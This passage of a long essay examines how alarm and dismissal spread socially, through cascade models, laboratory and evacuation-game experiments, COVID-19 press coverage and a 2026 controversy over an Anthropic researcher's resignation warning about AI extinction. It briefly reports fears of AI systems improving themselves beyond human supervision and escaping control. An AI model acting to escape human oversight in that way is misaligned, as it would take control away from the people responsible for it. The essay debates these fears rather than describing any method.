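There is also good evidence that journalists deferred to officials. In March, Mother Jones (2020) added a note to its January story on the flu, saying the story had reflected the CDC's guidance at the time. Deferring was usually sensible, since the CDC knew far more about viruses than reporters did. But officials often hedged, and news coverage didn't always include the hedges. Messonnier spoke only of the risk "at this time," which left open that it could grow, but Vox ruled out a pandemic with its "No."

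Some of the press ridiculed people who took precautions early. Vice mocked the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for a sign asking visitors not to shake hands, pointing out that business leaders had no medical expertise and that the CDC didn't recommend avoiding contact with people who had no symptoms. Marc Andreessen, who now calls fear of killer AI a category error, had warned about handshakes, according to Business Insider's *San Francisco declared a state of emergency*. By 5 March, a column in The Japan Times (2020) suggested that technology companies' precautions might be worth considering.

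Some early alarms deserved criticism. In January, the health economist Eric Feigl-Ding tweeted that the virus was "thermonuclear pandemic level bad", based on an estimate that each infected person would infect 3.8 others. An epidemiologist called this "fearmongering hyperbole", and *China Coronavirus* (Madrigal, 2020) reported that the researchers had already lowered their estimate to 2.5 when Feigl-Ding tweeted. He was still right to be alarmed, because even at 2.5, one case would lead to about 9,500 new ones in the tenth round of infection if nobody slowed the spread.

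The ridicule is documented, but its effect on other people is inferred. Messages that journalists or doctors sent to friends in February might show whether there was a reputational cascade.

Critics also say that journalists played down the virus because they feared looking racist. The Federalist's *Hypocritical Media Downplays Wuhan Virus For Weeks, Then Critiques Fox News* (2020) quotes the television host Tucker Carlson, who said that journalists "cared about being virtuous". Some writers did connect the two subjects. Richardson's *Scared of Coronavirus?* asked readers not to add fear of the virus to anti-Asian racism, and told them to wash their hands and get a flu shot. The racism was real, and DW reported that it had kept people of East Asian descent out of public places. But critics are again inferring that concern about racism led anyone to underestimate the virus. Their inference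 also doesn't explain the reassurance from *City Journal* or from the Fox News host Jesse Watters, whom Poynter quotes as saying that nobody should be "that afraid".

Other people had their own reasons to be reassuring. Powell (2020), a paediatrician, wrote that reassurance is what paediatricians most often provide, because they look for unlikely disasters and usually don't find them. He said that irrational people worried him more than the virus. The American Scholar's *How to Think About the Coronavirus* attributed some of the attention to a "Return-of-the-Spanish-Flu industry", but the pandemic came regardless of what people in that industry had to gain from fear. The article's explanation resembles the argument that warnings about AI are marketing.

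### Treating uncertainty as grounds for calm

The best-known criticism of the coverage is *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020), published that April by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten. It doesn't blame journalists for failing to foresee the pandemic, because the best forecasters failed too. On 20 February, "superforecasters" chosen by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for their excellent records gave only a 3 per cent chance that there would be 200,000 cases a month later, and there were more. The American stock market had reached a record high on 12 February.

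Alexander thinks the mistake was to treat a lack of proof as a reason for calm. People said there was no need to panic because the United States had only ten cases, which he compares to staying calm about an asteroid because it is still several weeks away. He accepts that journalists should usually rely on experts, but thinks they should have asked how confident the experts were. "It probably won't be a disaster" could mean a 2 per cent chance of disaster or a 30 per cent chance. If the experts meant 10 per cent, he says, the headline should have been that there was a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

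The flu comparison looks weak on this reasoning. In WVTF's radio report *Amid Coronavirus Scare, U.S. Counts Thousands Of Flu Deaths* (2020), an epidemiologist said that flu had killed 34,000 Americans the previous year and 61,000 the year before. If, to use invented numbers, there was a 10 per cent chance in late January of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, the new virus would have caused 50,000 deaths on average. It would then have deserved about as much concern as the flu, even though a pandemic was unlikely.

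Alexander uses a survey about cryonics, the freezing of people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them, to show that estimating a chance is different from deciding whether to act on it. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, put the chance of success at 12 per cent. A group with no interest in cryonics put it slightly higher, at 15 per cent. The forum users thought a small chance of a huge benefit was worth the price.

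Alexander thinks the CDC made a similar mistake about masks. The agency advised the public not to wear them because few good trials showed that they worked. He would have guessed an 80 per cent chance that masks helped and, since they cost very little, would have recommended them.

Alexander praises Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who wrote on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but still might be, and urged readers to stock up on food. Her forecast was wrong, but her advice was good. He also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for preparing people for COVID-19. In 2014 she had warned about Ebola in much the same way, citing a CDC projection that there could be a million cases by the end of the year, when in fact there were about 30,000. He doesn't count this against her, because she was saying the epidemic might be terrible and people should prepare.

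Judging warnings so generously is risky, because a careless alarmist could use the same defence. One check is to look at all of a person's warnings together. If someone gives each of many disasters a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten should happen.

Alexander also moves too quickly from uncertainty to action. He says that officials who didn't know how the virus would develop should "definitely" have stopped large gatherings. If ten outbreaks each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a pandemic, this policy would on average stop gatherings unnecessarily nine times. The bans might still be worthwhile if they lasted a few weeks, but perhaps not if they lasted a year. Stockpiling masks and developing tests are much easier to justify, because they cost less and would help in the next outbreak.

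### In defence of the reassurance

People had seen several outbreak alarms fade. In *Lessons from covid predictions*, a LessWrong user recalls predicting in January 2020 that online worry was probably overblown, because swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all died down. SARS was the closest precedent. According to BuzzFeed, it infected just over 8,000 people and killed 774, and quarantine helped stop it.

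Much of the coverage was also accurate about the present. With six known cases in the United States, an American was more likely to die of flu that week. Alarming forecasts could be far off too. BuzzFeed's article included an estimate that doctors might diagnose nearly 200,000 cases in China by early February, and the reported number was a little over 20,000. The writers who were wrong mostly made their mistakes when they went from describing current risk to forecasting. DW, for instance, said it wasn't yet possible to estimate the year's cases, and in the same sentence called it highly unlikely that they would reach the numbers for common viruses.

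Some of the coverage was not reassuring. On 4 February, KFF Health News published *Will Coronavirus Snowball Into A Pandemic?* (2020), whose full title added that some experts were optimistic and others weren't so sure. Lists of bad headlines, like the one in *The Federalist*, omit such articles, so we can't use them to tell what share of the coverage was reassuring. The articles may not have affected readers much anyway. Stover (2020) observes that after two months of heavy coverage, many Americans remained unconcerned until mid-March, when the virus began to disrupt their own lives. The availability heuristic would explain their lack of concern even if reassuring articles had no influence.

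Later in the year, coverage in major American outlets was unusually negative. *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, 2020) analysed about 20,000 articles from January to July. People classified 200 articles as strongly positive or negative, and a computer program used the phrases that distinguished them to classify the rest. It rated 91 per cent of stories in major US outlets as negative, compared with 54 per cent in major outlets elsewhere and 65 per cent in scientific journals. Adjusted for article length and week of publication, the gap between American and foreign outlets was 25 percentage points.

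Stories about rising cases outnumbered stories about falling cases by more than five to one, even while American cases were falling. Fox News was about as negative as CNN, so politics doesn't explain the pattern. Sacerdote and colleagues think the outlets were giving readers what they wanted, since the most popular stories in the New York Times were even more negative. A later version of the study, covering all of 2020, found similar gaps. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Covid Eeyorism of American Media* (2021) quotes its figures for the share of stories that were negative as 87 per cent in national US media and 51 per cent in international media.

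These results count against the idea that American journalists generally prefer to calm people down. But they provide little evidence about January and February, because the study covers stories about vaccines, case counts and reopening, most of which came later. Coverage can also be negative without exaggerating. An accurate report of a death toll is negative, and an article that reassures readers about one virus by describing how many people another has killed may contain many negative words. The St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) adds that nobody has defined the right amount of bad news. Major American outlets were also more likely than foreign ones to mention the benefits of masks and social distancing.

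### From one pandemic to AI

In early 2020, respected news outlets, doctors and a leading scholar of risk gave the same mistaken reassurance about COVID-19 within a few weeks of one another. We can't infer from this episode how often this happens, since people remember it because the warning came true.

Doubt about extinction from AI is also easier to excuse than doubt about the virus was. By late January 2020 the virus had killed more than a hundred people, officials were publishing new counts daily, and historians could describe the 1918 pandemic. People who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have no comparable figures.

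Many of the experts whom reporters called in January 2020 were reassuring, whereas about half the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or more. The survey thus gives a rough answer, for AI, to Alexander's question about the experts' confidence. By his reasoning, a 10 per cent chance would be a strong reason to prepare, but only if the estimate is meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

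Arguments about AI can repeat the error in the flu comparison, whatever the actual level of risk. Someone who says that biased software has hurt more people than rogue AI is right about the past, just as BuzzFeed was right that flu had killed more Americans than the coronavirus. But to conclude that rogue AI will remain the smaller problem, they need a separate argument about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to stop them.

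## Whether cascade theory treats dismissal and alarm alike

Kuran and Sunstein illustrated their 1999 theory with the scares over Love Canal, Alar (a chemical American growers used on apples) and TWA Flight 800 (an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996). Someone who learns the theory from these cases may look for a cascade when people are frightened, as Sunstein did in February 2020, but forget to when people are calm.

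The text is more balanced than its examples. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a Love Canal resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting. At first she finds people who agree with her and reads sceptical editorials. As the alarm grows, she meets fewer doubters, wonders whether she has missed something obvious, and eventually joins in, which leaves the remaining doubters more isolated. Kuran and Sunstein call this loss of dissenting voices an "unavailability cascade" and say that one accompanies every availability cascade. In their footnote about neglected dangers, which is part of this discussion, they warn that such neglect can lead to many deaths. A resident who worried about the dump while her neighbours called it harmless would go through the same steps.

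Kuran and Sunstein give other examples of pressure towards calm. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, environmental groups used the disaster to argue for stricter safeguards, and the oil and shipping companies that would have paid for them compared such groups to the boy who cried wolf. When a powerful lobbyist with a bad reputation says there is no danger, listeners may doubt him but still think it wise to agree in public. If global warming is serious but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic, those who privately agree may keep quiet, which delays action. Kuran and Sunstein think an availability entrepreneur does a service in such a case by speaking out.

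Their remedies lean more towards preventing false alarms. They would protect civil servants from "mass demands for regulatory change" and set up a public database of scientific information about risks. The database could correct misplaced calm as well as misplaced fear, but protecting officials from public pressure does little by itself to address a danger the public is ignoring.

### A chain that starts from even odds

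*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who make a choice one after another. Each person has a private clue and can see what everyone earlier chose, but not the clues they had. In the original model people adopt or reject a practice, but it works equally well for people who say "danger" or "safe".

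Suppose that the danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and that each person's clue is right 70 per cent of the time. Each person says whichever is more likely, that the danger is real or that it isn't, and flips a coin if the two are equally likely.

The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue matches what the first said, he says the same. If it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose both have said "danger" and the third person's clue points to "safe". She can't tell whether the second person followed his clue or flipped a coin, but she should still put the chance of danger at about 57 per cent, so she says "danger" too. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "danger" whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her and is in the same position. He and everyone after him say "danger" as well.

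This can easily go wrong. If the danger is real, the chance that the first two people both say "safe" is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

and the chance that they both say "danger" is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

In the other 21 per cent of cases they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. The chain therefore ends in false reassurance with a probability of 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. If the danger is unreal, the same sums give a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. For clues that are right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is

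(2 − p)(1 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

Even if the clues are right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain goes wrong about 6 per cent of the time.

So when the starting odds are even, dismissal and alarm are equally likely to spread by mistake. A long chain does little better than one person alone, who would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If 101 people all revealed their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000. The chain loses nearly all that information because people stop revealing their clues.

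An expert who speaks first can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's clue is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person should copy her, and so should everyone after him. If her clue were slightly less reliable than theirs, the second person would follow his own, and later people would be better informed. People would copy the expert in the same way whether it was Geoffrey Hinton warning of extinction or Yann LeCun saying he isn't worried.

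### When most people start out doubtful

Few people think extinction from AI is as likely as not. Suppose people start by giving a danger a 20 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4. Their clues are still right 70 per cent of the time, and they say "danger" only if they think the danger is more likely than not to be real.

A clue that points to danger multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, from 1 to 4 to 7 to 12. This raises the first person's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 37 per cent, which is still below 50, so she says "safe". She would have said "safe" with a reassuring clue too, so the second person learns nothing from her and reasons in the same way. If the danger is real and 100 people speak, all 100 will say "safe", even though about 70 of them will have clues that point to danger.

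They all answer honestly and without fear of ridicule, but their answers don't show what clues they had. If the first two had compared clues and found that both pointed to danger, they would have put the chance at 58 per cent and spoken up.

A lower threshold changes this. If people say "danger" whenever they put the chance above 30 per cent, the first person says "danger" or "safe" according to her clue, so the others learn what it was. But if she says "safe", the next person will say "safe" even if his clue points to danger, because the two clues cancel out and his estimate returns to 20 per cent. One reassuring clue at the start is enough to begin a cascade of calm, while a cascade of alarm begins only when clues for danger outnumber those against it by two.

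The table shows how a long chain would end for 100 suspected dangers, of which 20 are real.

| People say "danger" if they put the chance above | Real dangers that end in alarm (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 30 per cent | 12 | 9 |
| 15 per cent | 18 | 30 |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 80 |

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. A threshold of 50 per cent makes sense if the two are equally bad, 30 per cent if missing a danger is a little over twice as bad, and 5 per cent if it is 19 times as bad. Extinction would be far worse than a false alarm, so people who warn about it could defend a very low threshold.

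But a very low threshold hides evidence too. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a person whose clue is reassuring still puts the chance of danger at about 10 per cent, so she warns anyway. Everybody says "danger" from the start, and nobody learns of the reassuring evidence. If a researcher would have signed the 2023 extinction statement at a 5 per cent risk, we can't tell from her signature whether what she knows about AI has made her more worried or less.

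One solution is to ask people for a number, because an answer of "37 per cent" reveals a person's clue in a way that "safe" doesn't. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people generally end up choosing correctly when they can pick from a continuous range of actions instead of only two. This is a good reason to pay more attention to AI Impacts' survey, which asked researchers for percentages, than to lists of who is for and against the warnings. Such lists can hide the difference between a researcher who answers 10 per cent and one who answers 37, since both could truthfully say that AI probably won't kill everyone.

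### How a chain breaks

An informational cascade is fragile because it rests on the clues of the first few people, however many join later. In the even-odds example, even after a million people have agreed, a single piece of public evidence slightly less reliable than one person's private clue can make people use their own clues again.

The same is true of a crowd that doubts the danger. Suppose a public event points to danger and is as reliable as one private clue. A person whose own clue also points to danger now puts the chance that it is real at 58 per cent, and says so. If the danger is real, the chain's chance of ending in alarm rises from zero to 62 per cent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may have worked like this for some people who already had private worries about AI. It only had to make them worried enough to speak, which didn't require proof that AI could cause extinction.

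A chain of people is more likely to end correctly when more public evidence appears. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, with even starting odds and clues that are right 75 per cent of the time, a chain of 1,000 people ends correctly 81 per cent of the time with no public evidence and 98 per cent of the time with an average of ten pieces. But a vague announcement before anyone has spoken can leave some people worse off, because it may change what the first person says and so hide her clue from the others.

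Calm can last a long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite interviews with Iowa farmers who began planting hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941. On average, the farmers had known about it for nine years before they adopted it, and their most common reason was that a neighbour had. The economists cautiously suggest that the delay was a cascade of rejection, which ended as evidence of the corn's value arrived. But the farmers might have been waiting for prices to fall, or for a variety that suited their soil.

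Conformity that comes from fear of disapproval, by contrast, gets stronger as it spreads, because a dissenter has more to lose when more people conform. If people dismiss AI risk only because others do, one well-publicised incident should change many of their minds. If they go on dismissing it after several incidents, they may be afraid of what their friends would think, or they may have considered the incidents and found them unconvincing.

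### What people do in the laboratory

Real people follow one another less readily than people in the model. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports one of the first experiments. The experimenters chose one of two urns and showed each subject a private draw from it. The subjects then took turns guessing aloud which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. If the first guesses agreed, later subjects were most likely to be right if they made the same guess, whatever their own draw had been. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

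*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments and found that people rely too much on their own clues. When subjects would have earned more by following others, most did not. The average subject abandoned her own clue only if the odds against it were more than 2 to 1, though anything above even odds should have been enough.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, thought Weizsäcker's conclusion was too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the clues from the data, even though the experimenters had told the subjects how reliable they were. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Subjects who should have followed others did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87 per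 cent of what they could have earned. Subjects who should have trusted their own clue did so 92 per cent of the time and earned 93 per cent. People are therefore fairly good at learning from others, but they give their own clues too much weight.

This stubbornness makes a cascade harder to start. The third person in the even-odds example hears two people say "danger" but has a clue that points to "safe". The odds against her clue are only about 1.3 to 1, so the average subject in these experiments would stick with it, and the next person would learn what it was. In Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues' *Self-correcting information cascades*, subjects made long sequences of decisions, and their cascades kept forming and collapsing. When a new cascade reversed the old one, the new one was usually right.

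These results count against anyone, alarmed or calm, who says the other side is merely a cascade. But they apply best to people who have evidence of their own. A voter who has read nothing about AI has none to stick to and can only follow someone else. Laboratory subjects also know how reliable everyone's evidence is, whereas nobody knows how reliable an AI researcher's opinion about extinction is.

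### Reassurance in an evacuation game

The urn experiments involve no danger and give people no reason to prefer one answer. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) describes a game with both. The researchers gave each subject $2 and warned that a "disaster" might strike at any moment and take everything from anyone who hadn't paid $1 to leave. Players who avoided the disaster also earned 10 cents for every other group member who made the right choice, so people had a reason to be honest with each other.

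In the main experiment, 2,480 people played in 108 groups. They could press buttons marked "Safe" and "Danger", which changed a colour that four neighbours could see. Smaller groups had one member who knew whether a disaster would come, and her neighbours knew who she was. Half the games ended in disaster.

"Safe" signals spread faster than "Danger" signals, and whether they were true made no detectable difference. In groups of 20 that were heading for disaster, about 40 per cent of the players were signalling safety within ten seconds. When there was no danger, players in groups were less likely to waste a dollar on leaving than people who played alone. When there was danger, most kinds of group were slower and less likely to escape than people who played alone, and no kind did better. Players in groups of 20 that suffered a disaster earned 47 cents on average, but could have earned $2.90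 each if everyone had left.

A single warning influenced a neighbour more than a single reassurance did, but reassurance prevailed because people sent much more of it, often before they had heard anything. In classroom sessions of the game, some players said they had taken no news as good news. Others saw an informed player send a warning, pause and send it again, and concluded that she wasn't sure.

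The game resembles arguments about AI in one important way, since in both, carrying on is the default and stopping costs money. But in the game, Shirado and colleagues decided how often disaster struck, and players had only 75 seconds to act. The stakes were also tiny, and the researchers think people might leave more readily if they had more to lose.

People can improve with experience. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a later version of the game with several rounds. In the first round that ended in disaster, false reassurance spread further than true warnings, but after that, warnings spread further. Society can learn from ordinary software failures in the same way because they happen repeatedly, but it would have no chance to learn from extinction.

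### Why frightening messages can grow

Other experiments have found that fear of a risk grows as people pass on information about it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), the psychologists Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier had people pass information about a risk along a chain. The details gradually disappeared, but people's sense of the risk spread along the chain and grew stronger. In other researchers' similar experiments on food additives and nuclear power, messages became more negative as they were passed on, most of all for the topic people dreaded most. Showing people the original information again did not undo the effect, though people who knew more about the subject were less affected.

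In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants spent three minutes on each of six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, from sources as different as Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association. They then had 17 minutes to write a message about the chemical to someone else. They had to leave out most of the material, and may have kept the alarming parts because those seemed most useful to a stranger. People under stress amplified the risk less, so we shouldn't assume that the most anxious people spread alarm.

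These results seem to contradict the evacuation game, in which reassurance spread better. One likely reason is that players in the game lost half their money if they believed a warning, while people in the message chains lost nothing. If that is right, frightening claims about AI should spread well in conversation and headlines, where believing them requires no sacrifice, and poorly in boardrooms, where acting on them could mean delaying a product. A society could then have widespread talk of extinction but very little action. That would fit YouGov's finding that fear of AI and satisfaction with chatbots are both common, though people may just think their own use doesn't affect the danger.

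The chains don't always lead to alarm either. In Moussaid and colleagues' computer simulations, people's small initial biases became more extreme as a message passed between them, even when the message contradicted what they already thought. On that account, a frightening report could make a worried group more worried and a sceptical group more dismissive. Gaissmaier, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Perception*, wants scientists to communicate openly without scaremongering or giving people "a false sense of security".

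### Imagination, reputation and money

People who warn about a danger that has never happened have to take their examples from elsewhere. Kuran and Sunstein describe commentators who likened Love Canal to the Vietnam War, and newspapers that reported dioxin at 250 to 5,000 times the level the government considered safe. They argue that even people who knew such comparisons were exaggerated didn't discount them enough. The 2023 statement on AI likewise used pandemics and nuclear war as comparisons.

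People who dismiss the danger can also borrow a memorable example, such as Y2K, a disaster that didn't happen. Hearing a number can also influence a listener's estimate. Someone who thinks Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent is far too high may still settle on 3 per cent, when she would have said one in a million if nobody had given her a figure. So we can't assume that people will underestimate the risk of extinction just because it is hard to imagine, since their estimates depend partly on which comparison they heard first.

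Vivid examples don't always change what people do. The American media reported heavily on AIDS in the early 1980s, yet Kuran and Sunstein note that by the end of the decade a significant share of gay men were still having unprotected sex. They mention desire, the habits of friends and people's ability to rationalise as reasons. A person who finds AI useful at work may likewise hear many warnings and keep using it as before.

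Over time, dismissing rare disasters is better for a person's reputation than warning of them. Suppose Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is 10 per cent. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the decade will pass safely and whoever called him a crank will look wise. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to say that he was right. A columnist who cares only about her record should therefore dismiss the danger, even if she privately accepts his estimate. In the short run, alarm may do more for her career because readers pay attention to it.

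How much each view harms a person's reputation varies from group to group, so we can't say in general which side of the AI debate suffers more. Where the harm is large, one person speaking out may not reduce it. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, people who object to second-hand smoke look prissy, and nobody can change that by objecting alone.

Money also supports both sides, and it can buy repetition for either message. Investors in AI have far more to spend than most campaigners do, and they would lose a great deal if governments stopped AI development. But Anthropic has paid to elect candidates who support stricter rules, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who uses cascade theory to explain other people's enthusiasms, has paid to defeat them.

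### Risk attenuation

Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues proposed a broader theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compare news of a danger to a signal that passes through stations such as scientists, government agencies, reporters and friends. Each station can strengthen some parts of the signal and weaken others. People's reactions to what they hear then have further effects, such as falling house prices or new laws.

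Risk attenuation occurs when the stations make a danger seem smaller than experts judge it to be. One example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. People can't see or smell it, its victims die one at a time, and there is no company to blame, so radon rarely makes the news.

Attenuation, in which a risk comes to seem smaller than it is, can happen without a cascade. A reporter who drops the words "at this time" from an official's statement makes a danger seem smaller, even if she has never heard anyone else's opinion of it. If a thousand reporters each did this on their own, the public would be too calm even though no reporter had copied another. To tell whether a dismissal spread by cascade, we therefore need to know whether people took it from one another, as well as whether it was wrong.

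Applying the theory also requires an expert judgement to compare with the public's, and experts disagree about AI. The same level of public concern would look exaggerated compared with the least worried quarter of researchers in AI Impacts' survey, and too weak compared with the most worried quarter. The theory is easier to apply to narrower questions with better evidence, such as whether a particular model can break into a company's network.

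### Group identity as a rival explanation

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that people's beliefs about risk depend mainly on the groups they belong to. On his theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept claims that fit their group's values and to trust experts who seem to share them. For example, a dangerous factory would justify restricting business, so someone who values free enterprise may doubt the danger, while someone who distrusts big companies may believe in it. Both may be sincere and know a lot about the subject.

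In the cascade model, a little new public evidence can change everyone's mind in the same direction, but on Kahan's theory it can make people disagree more, because each group interprets it differently. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2009 with nanotechnology, which most Americans then knew little about. When they gave people balanced information about its risks and benefits, the views of people with different values moved in different directions. Nanotechnology is a useful comparison with AI because people had no famous disaster to remember and had to judge it largely from descriptions.

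So far, political identity doesn't explain opinions about AI very well. Andreessen, on the right, and Richard Seymour, on the left, both reject extinction warnings, while Leigh Phillips, also on the left, disagrees with Seymour about them. Both sides of the argument over regulation have given money to both Republican and Democratic politicians.

Kahan's theory may still apply to smaller groups, such as novelists, start-up founders or AI safety researchers. It may also come to fit the parties better if one of them makes AI risk its cause, as happened with climate change. Experimenters could check by asking people from several such groups how dangerous they think AI is, before and after giving them all the same account of an AI incident. The small average rise in concern that Hoes and Gilardi found after people read about extinction could hide a large rise in one group and a fall in another.

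## Alarm and dismissal side by side in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off waves of alarm and dismissal within a week of each other. Some people who dismissed his warning called it a panic, and some who shared it think doubters are in denial. An observer can ask both groups the same questions.

### From the resignation to the "hoax"

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked at OpenAI for more than two years and at Anthropic for four months. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter by Alexander Muse, he posted his resignation at 8:04 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger endorsed the statement 83 minutes later and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years.

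Neither man thought that existing AI could cause extinction. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon telling CNN's Anderson Cooper, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He feared systems that would improve themselves faster than people could supervise them, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported the CNN interview on 9 September. That day Geoffrey Hinton backed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

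The attacks on Coxon began almost at once. On 10 September Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The next day PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) suggested that someone had planned it. On Fox, David Sacks, an investor who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the warning a "well-orchestrated media op", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*.

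On 12 September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for slower AI development, and Altman put off OpenAI's public offering until 2027. Two days later Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He was soon calling himself "the Hoax Buster", a phrase Basu (2026) used in the headline *I am the Hoax Buster*.

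### Four critics who gave reasons

Gary Marcus published his reply to Anderson Cooper on 10 September. He began by defending Coxon against people who had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, perhaps after reading an inaccurate AI-written profile. They had also called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus then argued that the case for extinction is incomplete. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone do this well.

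People who fear extinction from AI often argue that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him. That is a fair argument about who would win, but it is less convincing about extinction, because a machine could defeat humanity and leave many people alive.

Philip Ball's essay in Prospect is about whom broadcasters treat as experts. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, journalists believe people in the industry, whether those people are excited or frightened, and either ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". She has a point, since people learn little about wars or epidemics from training language models. But they do learn something about what the next model may be able to do, so Coxon's and Hubinger's experience is relevant to part of the question.

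*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign against harms from AI. Jones blames journalists for repeating "round numbers" such as 10 per cent without asking for evidence. But he thinks rogue AI could attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and he worries that talk of extinction will make the public doubt those dangers too. He also says fears of losing control of AI haven't come true, but he doesn't mention July's attack on Hugging Face.

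Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, discussed that attack with Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. Kaplan has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so he doesn't deny that it works. But he ranks the risk of extinction "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow" and says that people believe in it because of films. This shows how low he thinks the risk is more than why he thinks so, and the comparison with aliens leaves out the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on developing AI.

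### Five tests

The model of informational cascades and Kuran's work on preference falsification suggest five questions to ask about any widespread opinion.

| Question | What we would expect in a cascade | Data from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does repetition add information? | Later speakers give no new reasons | News reports on both sides |
| Do the claims come from a few sources? | Many articles lead back to a few people | Incomplete records on both sides |
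| Do views move with evidence? | Slight news changes many minds, or no news changes what people say in public | No survey following the same people |
| Do anonymous and public views differ? | People say one thing openly and another in private | Coxon's word about AI executives; no data on people who dismiss the risk |
| Do dissenters pay a price? | Disagreeing costs friends, work or reputation | A few individual cases |

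Hubinger added to Coxon's posts because he still worked at Anthropic, gave a number, and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research there, supported Coxon under his own name. Much of the later coverage added little. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* quote many of the same passages from Coxon, so they mostly repeat one source, although LBC also reported Marks's support.

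Coxon offered little new evidence about the danger. He published no internal documents, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." His posts are good evidence that some AI researchers are frightened, which he said was their subject.

Dismissal spread in much the same way after Trump's posts. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* quotes five conservative hosts, including Sean Hannity, Ben Shapiro and Laura Ingraham, who all compared fear of AI to fear of climate change. Only Will Cain added much of an argument, which was that fear had set nuclear power back by half a century. The comparison to climate change is also poor, because the planet has warmed much as climate scientists predicted. But *The National Memo* is a left-leaning site that chose these clips to make a point, so we can't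 tell from them how many conservative hosts said something different.

Trump and Muse gave conflicting reasons for the same conclusion. Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the leading AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Muse thinks these companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. At most one of these claims could be right, so a listener should not have counted them as two arguments for ignoring the warning.

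### Tracing the claims

The claim that somebody orchestrated the warning comes mostly from Sacks and from Parker Thayer, an investigative journalist. *PJ Media* based its article on a post by Thayer. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) and L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* both reported what Sacks said. Muse draws on both Sacks and Thayer.

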